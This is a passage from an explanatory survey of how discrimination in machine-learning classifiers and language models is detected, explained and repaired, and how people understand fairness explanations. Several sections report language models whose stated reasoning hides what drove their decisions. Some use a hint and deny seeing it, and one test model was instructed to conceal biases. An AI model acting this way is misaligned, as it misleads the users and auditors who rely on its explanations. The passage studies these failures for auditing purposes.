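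| Dataset | Unrepaired | Trained on discovered cases | Trained on changed copies | Trained with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Census | 476,989 | 92,804 | 7,284 | 1,145 |
| Bank Marketing | 138,389 | 91,530 | 7,931 | 400 |
| German Credit | 367,765 | 144,650 | 14,773 | 12,471 |
| COMPAS | 372 | 928 | 241 | 31 |
| LSAC | 545,584 | 405,760 | 5,858 | 206 |
| Average accuracy | 80.4% | 79.9% | 79.1% | 79.8% |

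The penalty worked best on every dataset and reduced accuracy only slightly. But this test favours the penalty, because GRFT searches for cases using the score that the repair minimises. When Quan and colleagues used ExpGA on Adult Census instead, it found 602 cases in the network trained with the penalty and 326 in the one trained on changed copies.

Quan and colleagues change only the protected attribute, so a network can also avoid the penalty by relying on "husband" or "wife" instead of the sex field.

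### What an explanation adds to a repair

If the only aim is to reduce the number of discriminatory pairs, an explanation may not be necessary. The penalty removed more than 99% of the cases that GRFT could find in the Adult Census network without identifying any feature or region.

An earlier tool, Fair-AutoML, also works without an explanation. Nguyen, Biswas and Rajan (2023), in *Fix Fairness, Don't Ruin Accuracy*, built it on software that automatically tries out learning algorithms and their settings. Fair-AutoML looks for the combination with the lowest cost:

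cost = β × bias + (1 − β) × (1 − accuracy)

Suppose β is 0.5, one model has a bias of 0.20 and an accuracy of 85%, and another has a bias of 0.05 and an accuracy of 83%. Their costs are 0.175 and 0.11, so the search ranks the less biased model higher, without identifying why the first is biased.

Nguyen and colleagues tested 16 models with four measures of group fairness, which gave 64 cases to repair. They counted a repair as successful only if it offered a better trade-off between fairness and accuracy than replacing some of the model's predictions at random, because random replacement can also reduce bias at the cost of accuracy. Fair-AutoML succeeded in 60 cases, and earlier methods in at most 44. Across six earlier methods, 28% of attempts gave a worse trade-off than random replacement, and another 11% reduced both fairness and accuracy. They did not test pairs of individuals, so the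 60 repaired models may still discriminate against individuals.

An explanation can also help people the model has already refused. Retraining does nothing for them, but a lender can use a rule to find them and review their cases. A rule also lets a lender add a guardrail to a model it bought from another company and can't retrain. An engineer who knows that a model discriminates through the relationship field can check whether it still does after the repair.

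Akash and colleagues make a stronger claim for Remi, that guardrails could not reduce the number of unfair cases if the explanations were incorrect. This isn't quite right, because any guardrail that withholds enough decisions will reduce the number. A fairer test compares the rules with withholding decisions at random. The hiring rules pass easily, since they removed almost all the unfair cases by withholding a sixth of the decisions, but the rules for PG5 barely pass.

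As a simpler guardrail without rules, the lender could run the model on each applicant and on the applicant's counterpart, and withhold the decision only when the two outputs differ. In the hiring program, this would withhold the 2,250 unfair cases and no fair ones. Running a small network a second time takes almost no compute, and Remi has to build counterparts anyway to learn its rules. The rules are more useful when the lender doesn't know an applicant's sex or race, or isn't allowed to use it. The lender then can't build the counterpart but can still apply a rule based on other features.

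### Problems with passing cases to people

Reviewers still have to decide the cases that a guardrail withholds. Suppose a perfect guardrail on the hiring program withholds exactly the discriminatory cases. Leaving aside the top colleges, the program would then automatically hire about 9% of applicants in each group. Without the guardrail, it hires about 19% of applicants outside the ethnic group and 9% of those inside it, so the whole gap comes from the withheld cases. If the reviewers apply the program's old cut-off to these cases, they will hire the applicants outside the group, refuse those inside it, and restore the full gap.

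Reviewers may also be prejudiced. Lenders (2024), in *Targeted Approaches Against Discrimination*, points out that past loan decisions are likely to include refusals based simply on skin colour or gender, and models learn from such decisions. There is little reason to expect reviewers to do better now unless the process has changed.

Lenders et al. designed a classifier that withholds predictions it flags as discriminatory and passes those cases to a human expert with an explanation. The method first identifies subgroups at risk of discrimination, then uses *situation testing*, which compares a person's outcome with those of similar people. Finally, it calibrates how readily to withhold a prediction. Because it examines the individual as well as the subgroup, it might withhold fewer fair predictions than a guardrail that relies on rules alone.

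Lenders expects the explanation to help the experts make better-informed decisions. This is plausible if the explanation is specific. A reviewer who reads only "possible discrimination" might still refuse the applicant with rank 21 for attending a lower-ranked college. If the reviewer also learns that the program would have hired the same person outside the ethnic group, with a rank of 16, the problem is harder to overlook.

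Deferral can also create a new inequality. PG2's guardrail withholds the decision for everyone aged 18 to 20 with at most three prior offences. This removes the difference between men and women, but these defendants now wait for a reviewer while older defendants with the same record get an immediate answer. If age is also a protected attribute, the guardrail has replaced one kind of unequal treatment with another. The delay may be harmless for a credit card application but serious for someone in jail awaiting a decision on release.

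PG5's guardrail would send half of all defendants' cases to reviewers. If the court has too few reviewers, they may rush or start to approve whatever the program would have predicted.

### Checks before using a repaired model

An engineer should look for new discriminatory pairs with a search that was not used in the repair. Testing only the old pairs would miss a fault that has moved to other pairs, as in the example where retraining added 4 points to everyone's score. Running more than one search also helps, since ExpGA and GRFT gave different results for which Adult Census network was fairer. If changing the protected attribute would affect other features, the new counterfactuals should include those changes.

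Group fairness needs a separate test, because a network can ignore the sex field and still keep most of the gap between men and women, as Begley and colleagues' retrained network did. With a guardrail, the test should cover the final outcomes, including the reviewers' decisions.

The tests should also cover protected attributes that the repair did not target, separately and together. In an Adult Census network that Quan and colleagues had retrained on changed copies, GRFT found 5,808 unfair cases for age and 4,241 for race, but 13,012 when both could change. Testers should also check whom a guardrail delays, for example by comparing the share of decisions withheld in each age group.

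A low number of unfair cases doesn't show that a repair worked if the model has stopped distinguishing between people. One repair in Quan and colleagues' comparison trained the network to make predictions while hiding the protected attribute. On German Credit and COMPAS, none of the six search tools found any unfair cases in the repaired networks, because the networks gave every record the same output. On COMPAS, accuracy fell from 65.5% to 53%. Engineers should therefore report accuracy and the F1 score along with the number of unfair cases. For a guarded model, they should also report the share of decisions it withholds.

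Finally, the engineer should test the version that people will use. When Quan and colleagues fully compressed a repaired German Credit network, with age as the protected attribute, the number of unfair cases rose from 16,572 to 62,142. Akash and colleagues also recommend repeating the audit as the model or the population changes.

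## Explaining biased decisions by language models

The networks in the earlier experiments took tables as input, in which sex and race have their own fields. A language model can base its decision on a whole CV or letter. Few applicants state their race in a CV, but a human reader or a model can often infer it from a name, a college or a club. An engineer testing the model therefore has no single field to change.

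### Rewriting a CV

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tests hiring decisions with counterfactual CVs, made by changing "Neil" to "Neila" or "he" to "she" and leaving the rest of the text the same.

Changing the name and pronouns on a CV works if they are the only clues to the applicant's gender. But suppose the applicant chaired a society for women engineers. If nothing else changes, the CV describes a man who chaired a women's society, much like the women listed as husbands in Adult Census. If the rewrite deletes the society, the man loses a leadership post that the woman had. Replacing it with a general engineering society keeps the post, but someone has to judge whether the two posts are equally impressive.

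A clue can also carry several kinds of information. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) signalled race by adding membership of a college's alumni network to anonymous CVs. They compared two historically black colleges, Howard and Morehouse, with Georgetown and Emory, which they chose for their similar location and academic standing. They acknowledge that a college may still signal prestige or academic focus as well as race.

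Akash and colleagues do not claim that Remi can explain discrimination by language models. In text, changing a protected attribute can subtly alter the meaning. They write that Remi would need a counterfactual generator designed for the subject and a filter to reject rewrites that no longer make sense. An engineer would also first have to extract features from each text, such as years of experience from a CV, because a decision tree can't split on a paragraph.

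Arcuschin and colleagues use a second language model as such a filter. It rejected 42% of the attributes they had planned to test, because the rewrites also changed something else. Its ratings were within one point of human ratings 80% of the time. Some odd rewrites still passed, including one in which a loan applicant named Miguel Garcia had a Hindu affiliation.

### Asking the model for its reasons

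Unlike the networks in the earlier experiments, a language model can write an explanation of its own decision. Many models also write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Auditing for discrimination would be easier if an auditor could find it by reading the chain of thought.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave an early reason to doubt models' stated reasoning in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), this line of research began with experiments that added text suggesting a particular answer. The models' answers shifted towards the suggestion, but their reasoning never mentioned it. In later experiments, some models used a hint but denied seeing it.

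Karvonen and Marks also found no mention of race or gender in the reasons models gave for biased hiring decisions. They used tests in which three commercial models clearly favoured one group, and checked the models' reasons with a keyword search and with GPT-4o. They then looked more closely at Claude Sonnet 4, which was 10 to 11 percentage points more likely to interview black and female candidates. On 63 CVs, its decision changed with the demographic signal, but its reasoning never acknowledged the signal.

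*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's written reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint that influenced its answer. The steps it writes down may still contribute to the answer, but they can leave out other reasons, and a refused applicant needs to know those too.

The reasons a model states may do little to explain a biased decision, as a loan example from Arcuschin and colleagues shows. Claude Sonnet 4 received two applications that differed by one sentence about religion. It rejected one, citing the applicant's debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other, writing that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. The ratio can't explain why the decisions differ, because it was the same for both applicants.

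### Detecting a bias the model does not mention

Arcuschin and colleagues call an attribute an *unverbalized bias* if it shifts a model's decisions and the model rarely cites it as a reason. Their method needs no access to the model's internals:

1. A language model reads 30 of the applications and proposes attributes that might matter, such as religion or a formal tone. It doesn't see any decisions.
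2. It writes two versions of each application, one that emphasises the attribute and one that removes or weakens it.
3. The model under test decides on both versions.
4. A statistical test checks whether the changed decisions favour one version.
5. Another language model reads the reasoning in the pairs where the decision changed. If more than 30% of it cites the attribute, the method drops that attribute.

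For the fourth step, let b be the number of pairs in which the model accepts only the first version, c the number in which it accepts only the second, and n the number of all pairs. The effect size and the test statistic are

Δ = (b − c) / n

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Suppose a model screens 1,000 CVs, each in a woman's and a man's version. It selects only the woman for interview in 60 pairs and only the man in 20. The effect is 4 percentage points and the statistic is 40² / 80 = 20. If this were the only attribute tested, a value above 3.84 would be significant at the 5% level, but the researchers use a stricter threshold because they test many attributes.

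If the model had favoured the woman in 40 pairs and the man in the other 40, both results would be zero. This protects the test from noise, because a language model usually chooses its words partly at random and can judge the same CV differently on two runs. But the test would also miss a model that consistently favours women with some CVs and men with others, like the imaginary bank with green and purple applicants. To distinguish such consistent bias from noise, an auditor would have to run each version several times.

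The researchers tested seven models released in 2025, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. The table shows most of the unmentioned biases they found.

| Task | Favoured applicants | Models affected | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | women | 5 | 2.8 to 5.1 |
| Hiring | people with names or affiliations associated with black applicants | 5 | 2.7 to 5.1 |
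| Loans | women | 5 | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Loans | ethnic minorities | 2 | 2.0 to 6.0 |
| Loans | people with good English | 3 | 2.1 to 4.8 |
| Loans | people who write formally | 2 | 3.3 to 4.4 |
| Admissions | women | 3 | 2.6 to 6.0 |
| Admissions | ethnic minorities | 4 | 2.6 to 5.8 |

The smaller effects are uncertain, since a third of the detected biases have 95% confidence intervals that include zero. However, every gender effect favoured women and every racial effect favoured minorities, which would be very unlikely if they were all noise. The researchers warn that the direction of these effects could partly reflect other features of the CVs. They also use "bias" for any systematic shift, so a person still has to decide whether good English is a proxy for national origin or a fair requirement.

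The method was tested on one model given 40 secret biases, with instructions to hide them, and 40 open ones. The method detected 34 of the secret biases, always got their direction right, and correctly dropped all 40 open ones.

The definition counts race as mentioned even when a model dismisses it as "not a factor", so the method would miss a model that denied using race and then used it. This matters for Grok 4.1 Fast, which brought up one racial attribute in 67.5% of its original responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. Grok often added that such details were irrelevant to a loan. The method found no unmentioned biases in Grok's admissions decisions, but Arcuschin and colleagues note that the underlying biases remain.

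### How a realistic prompt brings bias out

Whether a test finds bias can depend on the rest of the prompt. Karvonen and Marks began with a simple hiring test like those used by earlier researchers, in which the model reads a CV and decides whether to interview the person. They added one of four instructions not to discriminate to the prompt, ranging from a short reminder of the law to a detailed set of fairness principles. In this setting, the models showed almost no racial bias.

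The researchers then added details that a real employer might include:

- the company's name and location;
- a description of its culture, from the careers page of a company such as Meta or General Motors;
- an instruction to accept only candidates in the top 10%.

With Meta's details, Mistral Small 24B's gap in favour of black candidates grew from 2 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer only yes or no. Asking for reasoning first removed these gaps, but adding the top-10% instruction brought them back. Wherever bias appeared, it favoured black and female candidates, although the gender gaps were generally smaller than the racial ones.

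The gaps remained about the same after the researchers deleted all phrases like "people from all backgrounds" from Meta's description, so this welcoming language doesn't seem to cause them. The researchers don't identify another cause.

The tests also leave out parts of real hiring, such as a detailed job description, and compare only two races and two genders. But the results show that a model that passes a simple pair test can still discriminate when an employer uses it. An engineer should run the test with the exact prompt the employer will use.

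### Removing a concept direction

Each layer of a language model represents every word, or part of a word, in a text as a long list of numbers called an *activation*, which we can treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A *concept direction* is a direction in this space along which activations vary with a concept, such as race or gender. If the model uses this direction to decide which job applicants to interview, removing the differences between applicants' activations along it should shrink the gap in interview rates between groups.

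Karvonen and Marks find the direction by comparing two sets of texts, such as applications from people with typically white and typically black names. Let r₊ and r₋ be the average activations for the two sets. They subtract one from the other, divide each number by its standard deviation σ, and scale the result to length one:

u = (r₊ − r₋) / σ, scaled to length one

The midpoint between the groups along this direction is

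b = ½ (r₊ · u + r₋ · u)

They then move every activation v to that midpoint:

v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the group averages are (4, 1) and (2, 1). The direction is then (1, 0) and the midpoint is 3. If two versions of a CV have activations (3.8, 5) and (2.2, 5), both become (3, 5), so the layers that follow process them identically. If the second version had been (2.2, 4.6), it would become (3, 4.6), and the two versions would still differ in their second number.

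The researchers do this for race and gender at every word and every layer. Setting the component to zero instead of the midpoint worked for some models but badly damaged the Gemma-3 models.

They tested the repair on four models whose internals are public. It reduced the gaps to less than 1 percentage point in most cases and less than 2.5 in all of them. It usually lowered the models' performance only slightly. The table shows their accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects.

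| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.92% | 79.82% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.67% | 75.19% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.29% | 76.18% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.19% | 69.48% |

In settings where the models had shown no bias, the share of candidates they accepted changed by at most 1.8 percentage points.

The directions came from short, artificial scenarios, but they also worked on real CVs. An earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan (2025) removed only about half of the bias and transferred poorly to new prompts.

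This repair is also evidence about the cause of the bias. When the researchers signalled race only through colleges, the models favoured the candidates from Howard and Morehouse. Removing a direction learned without information about colleges greatly reduced this gap. If the models had been responding only to prestige, removing it should have made little difference. The result supports the explanation that the models inferred race from the college and used it, which the reasons they gave did not reveal.

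It doesn't explain why the models favoured black candidates. The repair also needs access to the model's activations, so an employer that uses a commercial model over the internet can't apply it without the developer's help. The reported gaps are differences between groups, so an engineer should also count the remaining discriminatory pairs.

### Reading the features a classifier uses

To remove a direction, the engineer has to know which concept to look for. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks et al., 2024) presents SHIFT, a method that lets people discover unwanted concepts by inspecting the features a classifier uses.

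A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so its activity is hard to interpret. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. These items, called *sparse features*, tend to have clearer meanings. One might respond to medical vocabulary and another to language about women.

SHIFT has four steps:

1. Find the sparse features that contribute most to the classifier's predictions.
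2. Have a person judge whether each feature is relevant to the task, by looking at texts that activate it strongly and words it makes more likely.
3. Switch off the irrelevant features.
4. If necessary, retrain the classifier without them.

Marks and colleagues tested it on short professional biographies. They trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses, but all the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women. The classifier therefore could not learn from the labels whether profession or gender mattered. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

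The classifier used 67 features, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant. The second column of results shows how often the classifier's answers matched the person's gender, so 50% would mean no relation.

| Classifier | Correct profession | Matches gender | Accuracy for worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
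| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The retrained classifier did about as well as one trained on balanced data, although SHIFT never used that data. The researchers also tried to apply SHIFT to neurons but gave up because almost none were interpretable. Even when they used the balanced data to choose 55 neurons to switch off, the classifier's answers still matched gender 73.2% of the time.

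For a person who has to approve a repair, a description such as "a feature that promotes female-associated language" is far more useful than the neuron numbers in DICE's results. A colleague can look at the same texts and disagree with the description. This could happen often in hiring, where a feature that responds to career breaks might track both experience and motherhood.

The evidence comes from one task with two professions and from Pythia-70M, a very small language model. SHIFT also depends on a good sparse autoencoder, which takes a lot of compute to train, and it can't explain anything the autoencoder fails to capture. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) improved the result on the same biographies with an autoencoder specialised for the subject. But it selected the features automatically, by their effect on gender accuracy in the balanced data. This saves human work, but it requires gender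 labels and no longer shows that a person could have recognised the problem.

### Removing attention heads without a reason

*Attention Pruning* (Dasu, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) repairs a model by switching off some of its *attention heads*, the components that carry information from one word to another. The method doesn't interpret any of the model's parts. The effects of removing two heads don't simply add up, so it searches for a good combination to remove.

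Llama-2 7B has 1,024 heads and therefore 2¹⁰²⁴ combinations. Testing one takes about 13 minutes. The researchers instead measured a sample of about 27,000 combinations, using only part of the test data, and trained two small networks to predict the results for the rest. A prediction takes a third of a millisecond. Simulated annealing, which HyFair also uses, then looks for the combination with the lowest

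cost = ε × bias + (1 − ε) × perplexity

Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts real text, and ε sets how much weight to give to bias.

Bias here means differences in how toxic the model's replies are when prompts mention different gender groups, not unfair decisions about applicants. A classifier scored the toxicity of the replies, and the bias figure is the sum of each group's distance from the average. For GPT-J 6B, this figure fell by about 40%, from 0.446 to 0.264, while perplexity rose from 11.7 to 13.2. For Llama-2 7B, bias fell by about a fifth and perplexity rose from 6.8 to 7.2.

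A low bias score isn't enough to show that a repair worked, because a model that produces meaningless text can also score low. In GPT-Neo 125M, removing attention heads at random reduced bias even more than Attention Pruning did, but it raised perplexity from 36 to over 54 million.

Listing the removed heads doesn't explain what they did. Repairing gender bias also reduced bias about race, nationality, sexual orientation and age in all six models, by up to 65%. This side effect is welcome, but it suggests that the heads influenced toxic language in general and were not specifically responsible for gender bias.

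### Translating activations into text

Written reasoning may become less informative as models improve. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This improvement has increased interest in methods that translate activations directly into words.

The main one is the *natural language autoencoder*, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It consists of two language models. One receives an activation h and writes a short description, and the other receives only the description and tries to reconstruct h. Training rewards both for reducing

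error = ‖h − reconstruction‖²

The descriptions can reveal things that appear nowhere in the original model's answer, including a user's apparent gender or occupation. They have also helped researchers find out why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions kept referring to Russian long before the answer began, as if the user were a Russian speaker, so the researchers searched the training data and found prompts that someone had translated into English without translating the answers.

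But many of the individual claims are false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than claims about specific details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several words. In their models, the rate of false claims stayed about the same during training. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Chen (2026) found that unsupported details increased with training, even as the descriptions became more useful for predicting behaviour. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced the number of false claims by briefly rewarding true ones at the end of training.

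The reward is part of the problem. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. An experiment in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) supports this. A scoring model ranked the true description above descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was a fluent version of the same description with one to four false claims, the model ranked the true one higher only 56% to 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) likewise finds that a description can pass the reconstruction test without matching how sensitive the model is to a change.

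A true description of what a model represents may not give the reason for its decision. Suppose the description of how it represents a CV includes "female applicant". The model may represent her gender only so that it can write "she" later. To explain why it rejected the applicant, we need to know whether it would have decided differently if it had represented her as a man.

Bazzani and Mossing tested this kind of question. They gave a model 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct answer marked, followed by one with a wrong answer marked. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the mark and ran it again to see whether the mark had caused the mistake. A judge then tried to work this out from the autoencoder's description. The judge's results improved early in the autoencoder's training but then plateaued, and none of the researchers' changes to the method helped. They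 suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) reached a similar result with ordinary prompts. It tested three tools that read a model's activations to see if they helped predict whether editing a prompt would change the model's behaviour. None improved on predictions made from the conversation alone. Where an edit did change the behaviour, the cause appeared explicitly in the autoencoder's output for only 0.6% of the claims.

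An auditor can answer the question about the CV more reliably by rewriting the CV and running the model again. The descriptions are still useful for choosing what to rewrite, particularly if they mention an attribute nobody had thought to test.

An auditor can also edit a description, convert both versions back into activations, and add the difference to the model's own activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used this to change the planned rhyme in a poem from "rabbit" to "mouse", and it worked about half the time. An auditor could replace "female applicant" with "male applicant" in the same way. A changed decision would be evidence that gender mattered, provided random edits of the same size didn't change it too. If the decision stayed the same, the edit might simply have failed.

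## How well people understand explanations of unfairness

A correct explanation of unfairness won't help anyone the model has refused unless somebody understands it and acts on it. Researchers who test explanations on people have measured four different outcomes:

- *feeling that one understands*, which people report on a rating scale;
- *understanding*, which a quiz can test;
- *spotting the bias*, which means recognising that a model is unfair, and to whom;
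- *deciding more fairly* when using the model's advice.

People can achieve any one of these without the others. For example, a loan officer could read a chart correctly and see that the model penalises women, but still follow its advice on every application.

### Confidence and tested understanding

In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured every outcome on this list except fairer decisions. They built FairAware, a dashboard for people in hiring who have no technical training. It shows how fairly a program suggests vacancies to job seekers. The researchers invented the 10,000 job seekers and gave two fewer skills on average to women and to people aged 54 or over. The program matches people to vacancies by their skills, so these groups get fewer suggestions.

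The dashboard shows four metrics for each group:

- *Group balance* compares how often the group gets a suggestion with the average.
- *Impact ratio* divides the group's rate by that of the most favoured group.
- *Consistency* is the share of similar candidates who got the same result.
- *What-if fairness* is the share of people whose result would change with their protected attribute, as in a pair test.

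FairAware also combines the four into an overall score, using weights the user can adjust. A separate page shows a causal graph of how attributes such as sex and work experience are related.

The participants were 35 human resources (HR) employees and 35 job seekers. After a nine-minute tutorial they took a quiz, then used the dashboard for about 17 minutes and took the same quiz again. One question was what an impact ratio of 0.75 means (if 10% of men get a suggestion, 7.5% of women do). For other questions, they had to predict what the dashboard would show or explain a metric in their own words.

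The median quiz score rose from 39.6% before participants used the dashboard to 43.2% afterwards, a difference of less than half a point out of 12.5. The improvement was statistically significant, but no comparison group took the quiz twice without using the dashboard, so the improvement may have come from seeing the questions a second time.

The low scores don't necessarily mean the participants understood little about fairness. Questions involving the overall score, which is specific to FairAware, carried 72% of the points, while those asking directly for definitions of metrics carried only 16%. The researchers also made some questions difficult on purpose.

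Participants were poor judges of their own understanding. Self-rated understanding had a correlation of only 0.26 with the second quiz score, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that both rank people in the same order. Self-ratings correlated more strongly with people's prior familiarity with fairness metrics (0.51) and with graphs (0.44). People who found the tasks mentally demanding rated their understanding lower, though their quiz scores were not significantly worse. One confident participant justified some answers with "because it is very clear", while others gave good answers but rated themselves modestly.

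An employer would probably ask its most experienced staff to use such a tool, but Verheyden and colleagues warn that these people may be the most at risk of overconfidence. The HR employees scored no better on the quiz than the job seekers.

The results for the causal graph are discouraging for explaining proxies. The graph was meant to help people identify which other attributes might have influenced a bias, but only 10 of the 70 participants used it for that task. Seven people called the graph the most helpful part of the dashboard, but only two of them had used it for this task. Five others said it was hard to read but interpreted it correctly in the quiz. Participants had little time to learn a new kind of diagram, so they might do better with practice.

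### Spotting the bias

Participants did better when they only had to find the bias. FairAware asked them to choose an attribute and name the group that suffered most, and 42 of the 70 (60%) answered correctly. Of the rest, 14 were wrong and 14 gave unclear answers, typically "gender" instead of "women". Some of those who gave unclear answers may have known the right group, so the true share could be as high as 80%.

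Time on task was the only significant predictor of success, though a separate comparison found that successful participants were younger. The result for time doesn't prove that a longer session would help everyone, because careful people may simply take longer. Quiz scores, self-rated understanding and mental effort did not predict success. The dashboard shows which groups have the worst scores, so a user can find the right group without knowing what the scores mean. Such a user would have trouble with a harder task, such as deciding which metric matters most for a particular job.

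An earlier experiment tested whether people recognise discrimination in individual cases. Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, showed 160 crowd workers predictions about whether defendants in the COMPAS data would reoffend. Each worker judged six defendants, and for two of them a model trained on the original data would have made a different prediction if their race had been different. The workers rated the fairness of each prediction from 1 to 7, after reading one of four kinds of explanation:

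- *Influence* explanations showed the weight of each feature in the model.
- *Demographic* explanations gave the share of past defendants in each category, such as an age group, whose outcome matched the prediction.
- *Sensitivity* explanations listed changes to the record that would reverse the prediction.
- *Case-based* explanations described what happened to similar defendants.

When race affected the prediction, the sensitivity explanation included a statement that the defendant would have got the other prediction if he had been white. Workers rated race-dependent predictions as less fair than the others. This difference tended to be larger with sensitivity and case-based explanations, which concern one defendant, than with the two kinds that describe the whole model or its data.

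But the sensitivity explanation lowered the ratings only among people who already thought it unfair to use race. A third of the workers considered race a fair or neutral feature. An explanation can show such people that race changed the prediction, but they may still see nothing wrong with that. This finding needs confirmation because it emerged only after Dodge and colleagues added the workers' prior opinions to the analysis. Before that, they had found no significant sign that sensitivity explanations stood out for the model trained on the original data, as they had expected.

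Fairness ratings are an ambiguous measure of how well an explanation works. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review of studies on perceived fairness, found that explanations raised ratings in some settings and lowered them in others. Ratings fell, for instance, when explanations helped people see that outcomes were uneven. If a model discriminates, a lower rating is the correct response, but a company that wants to reassure its customers may consider the explanation a failure.

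### Protected features and proxies

People find it much harder to recognise discrimination through a proxy than direct discrimination. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*. With advice from a deliberately biased model, 350 online participants predicted whether loan applicants would repay on time. For some participants, the model used the applicant's sex, and for others, the applicant's university, which could be a women's college.

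Each participant first judged ten applicants. The model predicted on-time repayment for three of the five men and two of the five women, so the women's rate was 67% of the men's. Some participants also saw a bar chart of how each feature contributed to the prediction. The researchers then told everyone that the model failed the "80% rule", an American guideline under which the disadvantaged group's acceptance rate should be at least 80% of the other group's. Some participants whose model used universities also learned which universities were associated with women. Everyone then judged ten more applicants.

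The table shows the main results. "Disclosure" here means telling people both about the bias and about the link between universities and sex.

| Comparison | Recognised the unfairness | Equality of acceptance rates |
|---|---|---|
| Model uses sex: chart or no chart | more with the chart | worse with the chart |
| Model uses university: chart or no chart | no clear difference | worse with the chart |
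| Model uses university, no chart: before and after disclosure | more after disclosure | no clear difference |
| Model uses university, with chart: before and after disclosure | more after disclosure | better after disclosure |
| Model uses university: chart and disclosure, or neither | more with both | no clear difference |

When the model used applicants' sex, the chart helped people recognise the bias, yet those who saw it accepted fewer women. Goyal and colleagues suggest that explanations can help people rationalise unfair predictions, and participants' comments support this. After learning that the model was biased, one person wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to". Some people who saw no chart relied on their own opinions of the universities, while some who saw one wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college", although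 the researchers had chosen colleges with similar rankings.

Disclosure made decisions fairer among people who had seen the chart (last two rows of the table), but their decisions were still no fairer than those of people who had received neither the chart nor the disclosure. The disclosure therefore seems mainly to have undone the harm from the chart. Practice could also explain part of the improvement, because every group had received some disclosure when it judged the second ten applicants. It can't explain all of it, because participants without a chart had the same practice and their decisions became no fairer.

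Despite these results, the participants' decisions were fairer than the model's own predictions in every condition.

### Fairer results without better judgement

Even when decisions become more equal, people may not have got any better at recognising bad advice. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 600 lay people to read 14 short biographies and decide whether each belonged to a professor or a teacher. Everyone received the same advice, whose errors followed gender stereotypes:

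| | Advice: teacher | Advice: professor |
|---|---|---|
| Women who are teachers | 3 | 0 |
| Women who are professors | 3 | 1 |
| Men who are teachers | 1 | 3 |
| Men who are professors | 0 | 3 |

One group of participants saw no explanation. Another group saw explanations that highlighted words related to the job, such as "faculty" or "kindergarten". The remaining participants saw explanations that highlighted words associated with gender, such as "husband" and "wife".

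Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?* found that people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to reject the AI's advice if they saw gendered words highlighted instead of job-related ones. But they were no better at telling wrong advice from right, and accuracy was about the same in all three groups. The gendered highlighting made error rates more equal between men and women, while the job-related highlighting made them less equal.

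The table shows how errors can become more equal while accuracy stays the same. Suppose a participant who follows all the advice gets 8 of the 14 biographies right. This participant mistakes three of the four women professors for teachers but none of the men professors, a gap of 75 percentage points. Another participant distrusts the advice about women and randomly picks two of the women it labels "teacher" to change to "professor". If one of the two is a professor and the other a teacher, this corrects one mistake and adds another. The total is still 8 out of 14, but the gap for professors falls to 50 points. The gap for teachers also falls, from 75 points to 42, because this participant mistakes a woman teacher for a professor.

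If the aim is to spread errors more evenly, the distrustful participant has done better. But the participant is now wrong about the woman teacher, whom the model got right, and would have treated her the same way regardless of what else was in her biography.

Explanations that look harmless can lead people to trust biased advice. Schoeffer and colleagues found that participants considered the advice fairer when they saw the job-related words, although it contained exactly the same stereotyped errors. People who considered it fairer also rejected less of it. A model that has replaced an obvious clue to gender with a subtle proxy could gain trust in the same way.

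### Does an explanation of bias make parole decisions fairer?

The charts and highlighted words in these experiments explained predictions, and participants had to work out for themselves whether the model was biased. Daish and colleagues instead tested a chart that describes the bias directly, showing how biased the model is, against which racial group, and how much each feature contributes. They simulated both the charts and the AI's advice.

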